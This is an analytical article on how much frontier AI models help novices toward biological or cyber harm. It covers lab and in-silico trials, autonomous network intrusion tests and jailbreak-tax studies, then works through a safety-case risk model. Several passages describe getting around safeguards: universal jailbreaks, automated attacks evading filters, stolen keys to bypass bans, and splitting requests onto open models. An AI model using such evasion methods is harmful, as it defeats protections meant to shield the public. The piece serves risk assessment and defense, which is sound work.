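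Anthropic ran newer trials for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. People who wrote a virology protocol with its help made 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for people who used Claude Opus 4.6, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the company's tests. Nobody produced a complete protocol. If critical failures occur independently at a constant rate, the chance that a protocol contains none is

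$$e^{-4.3}\approx 1.4\%\qquad\text{or}\qquad e^{-6.6}\approx 0.14\%.$$

Cutting failures by a third would then make a flawless protocol ten times as likely, although nearly every attempt would still fail. But the failure count is noisy. Users of Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than users of the newer Opus 4.6, which is unlikely to have been the worse model. In a separate trial about catastrophic scenarios, no plan counted as both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

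### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people do hands-on biology work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. The study randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

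Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

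The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues sized the trial assuming many more would, and experts and experienced forecasters surveyed separately also expected far too many to finish.

| Completion of the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast in the survey | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

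With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Partial progress is more informative. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the control group succeeded, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps.

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which they added after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, and a tenfold increase looks very unlikely for novices using those models.

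### Why plans and laboratory work give different answers

Novices can copy a model's text into a written plan, but they have to culture cells by hand. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group also came to believe less strongly that the models were helping them.

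Novices also have trouble noticing a model's mistakes. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first orders sooner than the control group, but was no more likely to order the right things. An expert might have caught the errors or asked a better question. Using the models more didn't seem to help, since heavy users were no more likely than light users to succeed at growing cells.

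Computer-based tests show much larger effects than the laboratory did. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Its headline figure, that novices became 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), appears to be an odds ratio. The share of correct answers rose by a factor of about 3.5.

The estimates of uplift therefore shrink as the work becomes more physical, from about 3.5 for questions on a screen to 2.5 for written plans and 1.4 in the laboratory. This pattern is only suggestive, because the trials used different people, models and scoring, and covered different parts of the problem. Participants in Anthropic's planning trial had to work out how to acquire a weapon, while Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and all the materials. AI might help a lot with a stage that the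 laboratory trial left out.

All the laboratory results come from models more than a year old. Mythos Preview, working alone, scored 57% on a virology troubleshooting test where experts averaged 22%. But high scores on such tests were also the reason to expect a large effect in 2025, and none appeared. Finding out how much has changed would require repeating the laboratory trial.

Newer tests of models working alone also have a problem with unequal effort. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's biology testing for Claude Mythos 5.1, estimates that in one task comparing the model with people, the people had two to ten times as many resources. A model that loses under those conditions might win with equal resources.

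### Cyberattacks without a human participant

In cybersecurity, much of the newest evidence comes from tests with no human participants, because models can now carry out whole attacks by themselves. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports one such test on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted way in.

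GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. With 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is at least 78%.

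The test conditions favoured the attacker. The models' cyber safeguards were off, and the network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, as though someone had already broken in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the test therefore can't show whether the model would avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage. It adds that the network was smaller than most companies', which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search.

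*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, covers attacks on real software. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels may not be a good guide to which challenges are hard for a model.

These tests bear on uplift, although none of them is an uplift trial. A novice who can hand the whole attack to a model no longer needs the skill that the Boston-area students lacked in the laboratory. For that novice, the relevant comparison is between the model and the best other model they could use. On Zero Energy, both Astra models always succeeded, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

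The other options keep improving. In April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on The Last Ones, an older network that the AI Security Institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Open models trail the best closed ones by about seven months on that network, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A run there cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A model with cheaper runs can still cost more per success if it rarely succeeds. The AI Security Institute cautions that open models may not match the most recent jumps in ability as quickly.

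The $168 excludes the labour of getting past the safeguards. If that took six hours, as it did for AISI's experts on GPT-5.5, it would cost $834 at $139 an hour, about five times as much as the attack itself.

### Whether a jailbroken model still helps

A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, for instance by burying the question in distracting text. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured this loss by training models to refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, using jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and checking whether the answers were right. One jailbreak cut accuracy on school-level maths problems by up to 91%, while others barely reduced it. A jailbreak's success rate didn't predict how much it reduced accuracy, and accuracy fell just as much in the more capable models of the time.

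Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) that the jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, has since shrunk in stronger models. They tested 28 jailbreaks, many from professional red teams and the company's bug bounty, on five sets of biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its maximum thinking setting. Weaker models often couldn't understand disguised requests that stronger ones could.

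Multiple-choice questions understate the loss in weak models because guessing still earns points. Haiku's average fell by 20.4 points, which implies a drop from roughly 62% to 41%. If guessing would score 25%, the jailbreaks removed more than half of Haiku's advantage over guessing. Zhu and colleagues also reported the best score from ten ways of asking each set of questions. A real attacker who couldn't check the answers wouldn't know which way was best, and would probably do a little worse.

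The most worrying result is that AISI's automated attack got 92% to 100% of 25 test requests past Anthropic's filters while reducing Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. Versions that were better at evading the filters didn't produce worse answers.

Longer tasks may be different. In a preliminary test where the model worked as an agent, some jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. A jailbroken Astra might therefore do worse on Zero Energy than Astra with its safeguards switched off. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to rely on the tax when they argue that a model is safe, which seems right given how quickly the tax shrank on the question sets.

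### From evasion time to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) connects attacker effort to harm in a single calculation. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some level. This one covers novices who have less than $30,000 and would need more than two weeks to cause large-scale harm.

One method starts with a red team and a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. Each tester's results become an evasion cost curve. A grader compares each answer with one from an unprotected model and scores it from 0 (no help) to 1 (equally helpful), so a jailbreak that makes the answers less helpful scores lower.

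The developer tests account bans separately, because real bans would keep interrupting the search for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when the system would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A different team determines the length of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

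The next step is to move from requests to success. Let $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ be the chance that someone succeeds after investing time $t$ with an unprotected model, and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ the chance with safeguards in place. If a person makes $Q$ requests a day and needs time $E(r)$ to get past the safeguards for $r$ requests, then

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

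In the equation, safeguards only cause delay. A person with the same answers has the same chance of success, but reaches that point $E(r)$ days later.

A delay reduces risk only if some people give up, so the model also needs the distribution of time that would-be attackers are willing to invest, $f_T(t)$. With $a$ attempts a year and damage $D$ from each success, the annual risk is

$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt.$$

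The developer calculates this for the protected model and for a world without the model, and the uplift is the difference. Clymer and colleagues' equation for the world without AI contains $p_{\text{pre}}$, the curve for an unprotected model. This is apparently a misprint for $p_{\text{none}}$, the curve without AI, which they define but don't use there. As printed, the equation would mean that a model with safeguards could never add any risk.

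### A worked example

In this invented example, someone with an unprotected model has no chance of success until the model has answered 60 requests, and a 10% chance after that. At two requests a day, 60 requests take 30 days, and 20% of would-be attackers persist that long. The risk per attempt is 20% of 10%, or 2%.

Safeguards add 40 days to the work an attacker needs for a 10% chance of success, bringing the total to 70 days, and only 4% of attackers persist that long. Without AI, the same chance takes 100 days of work, and 1% persist.

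| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Risk per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without safeguards | 30 | 20% | 2% |
| AI with safeguards | 70 | 4% | 0.4% |
| No AI | 100 | 1% | 0.1% |

The unprotected model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds by 1.9 percentage points, and the protected model raises it by 0.3. At 50 attempts a year, we would expect one success every year with the unprotected model, one every five years with the protected model, and one every 20 years without AI.

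The result depends heavily on how quickly people give up. In the example, the share who persist falls fivefold between day 30 and day 70. If it falls at a steady rate, it halves about every 17 days. A jailbreak that takes seven hours to find, the time AISI's expert needed for one model, would add about one working day to a project that already takes a month, and would reduce the risk only from 2% to 1.9%. If a novice needed 20 times as long, the delay would be about 17 working days and the risk would be about 1%.

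Average delays can also be misleading. Suppose half of attackers get past the safeguards at once and the other half need 80 days. The average delay is still 40 days, but the risk is about 1% instead of 0.4% because half of attackers face no delay. Clymer and colleagues treat $E(r)$ as a random quantity for this reason. A developer who averaged the testers' curves before calculating the risk would underestimate it.

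The delay may also depend on bans. Suppose the 40 days consist of 25 days of jailbreaking and five bans that each take three days to get around. An attacker with a supply of stolen keys, as several attackers in Anthropic's misuse reports had, could avoid the 15 days spent on bans. The risk would rise to about 0.7%, even though the jailbreaks would be no easier to find.

The jailbreak tax helps the defender. If every answer lost 40% of its value, an attacker might need 100 answers instead of 60. With a universal jailbreak, this would add another 20 days and reduce the risk from 0.4% to about 0.16%. With the 7.7% loss that Zhu and colleagues measured for Opus 4.6, the risk would be about 0.36%, almost the same as with no tax.

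Most of the inputs are expert judgements, which can be wrong. The forecasters surveyed about the laboratory trial, for example, expected AI to more than double the completion rate. They overestimated the risk that time. Nobody has measured how long people who intend mass harm will persist, and no trial could recruit them.

### When someone shares a jailbreak

These figures assume that every attacker has to defeat the safeguards on their own. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, $E(r)$ falls to nearly zero for everyone who finds it. In the example, the time needed returns to 30 days and the risk to 2%, as though the safeguards didn't exist.

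Two safeguards that each delay an attacker by 40 days can differ greatly in how easily that delay can be removed. If the delay comes from searching for one universal jailbreak, a single post sharing it online can remove the delay for other attackers. If it comes from finding 60 separate jailbreaks that take two-thirds of a day each, someone would have to share all 60 to remove the whole delay.

Risk rises gradually after a jailbreak appears, because attackers still have to do the rest of the work. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears, and the risk took three months to cross their threshold. They therefore consider it safe for a developer to take a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access, although they call the one-month figure an arbitrary placeholder and the simulation's inputs highly uncertain.

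In the worked example, a month would barely be enough. Someone who starts on the day of publication finishes on day 30, but someone who already has answers to 40 of the 60 requests needs only ten more days. The people closest to success benefit first, so a developer should base the deadline on them, not on a new starter. The simulation also assumes that publication doesn't attract more attackers. If attempts doubled to 100 a year, the expected number of successes would be two a year, higher than with the unprotected model in the table.

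Clymer and colleagues propose that a developer's red team keep working after release, watching for jailbreaks on social media and black markets and buying them if needed. The developer would then update its risk estimate when a jailbreak becomes available, rather than months later when somebody uses it.

### Is time the only barrier?

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model. They accept that some are false, but argue that a developer can choose the inputs so that the errors exaggerate the risk. The most doubtful assumption is that AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.

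About 94% of each group in the laboratory trial failed even though everyone had eight weeks and free equipment and materials, so skill was a barrier. Outside a trial, money, access to materials and fear of arrest are barriers too. The model can account for these with a low chance of success, such as the 10% above, but it still assumes that safeguards only delay attackers. A person whom the company reports to the police may be stopped entirely, however patient they are, and in such cases the model overestimates the risk.

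It can also underestimate the risk. A model's encouragement, or a sense of steady progress, might lead people to persist longer. If 8% rather than 4% persisted for 70 days, the risk with safeguards would double to 0.8%. AI might also persuade more people to try, or help them do more damage when they succeed. Neither effect is a change in time, and a cautious estimate of $E(r)$ would not make up for either.

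Two other assumptions are that an attempt takes at least two weeks, and that the attacker makes a fixed number of requests a day and gains nothing from making more. These are plausible for laboratory work, where cells take days to grow, but they fail badly in cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to take over Zero Energy, so an attacker with a shared jailbreak could finish long before a one-month deadline. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an open problem.

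The model also assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order whether or not there are safeguards. In practice they could split the requests between the protected model and an open one, or drop the requests that cause the most trouble. Suppose an open model can answer 50 of the 60 requests, and each of the other 10 needs its own jailbreak, which takes two-thirds of a day. The delay falls from 40 days to about a week, and the risk rises from 0.4% to about 1.5%. Splitting the requests would save no time if the 40 days went into finding one universal jailbreak, because the other 10 would still need it.

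The remaining assumptions are that attempts are independent and that a fixed number occur each year, evenly spread. Attempts aren't independent when attackers train one another, as Boko Haram's did. This doesn't change the expected number of successes as long as each attempt keeps the same chance of succeeding, but it makes successes more likely to cluster. Five attacks in one month could overwhelm hospitals that would cope with five over 20 years, but the model would assign both the same damage because it multiplies the number of successes by a fixed $D$.
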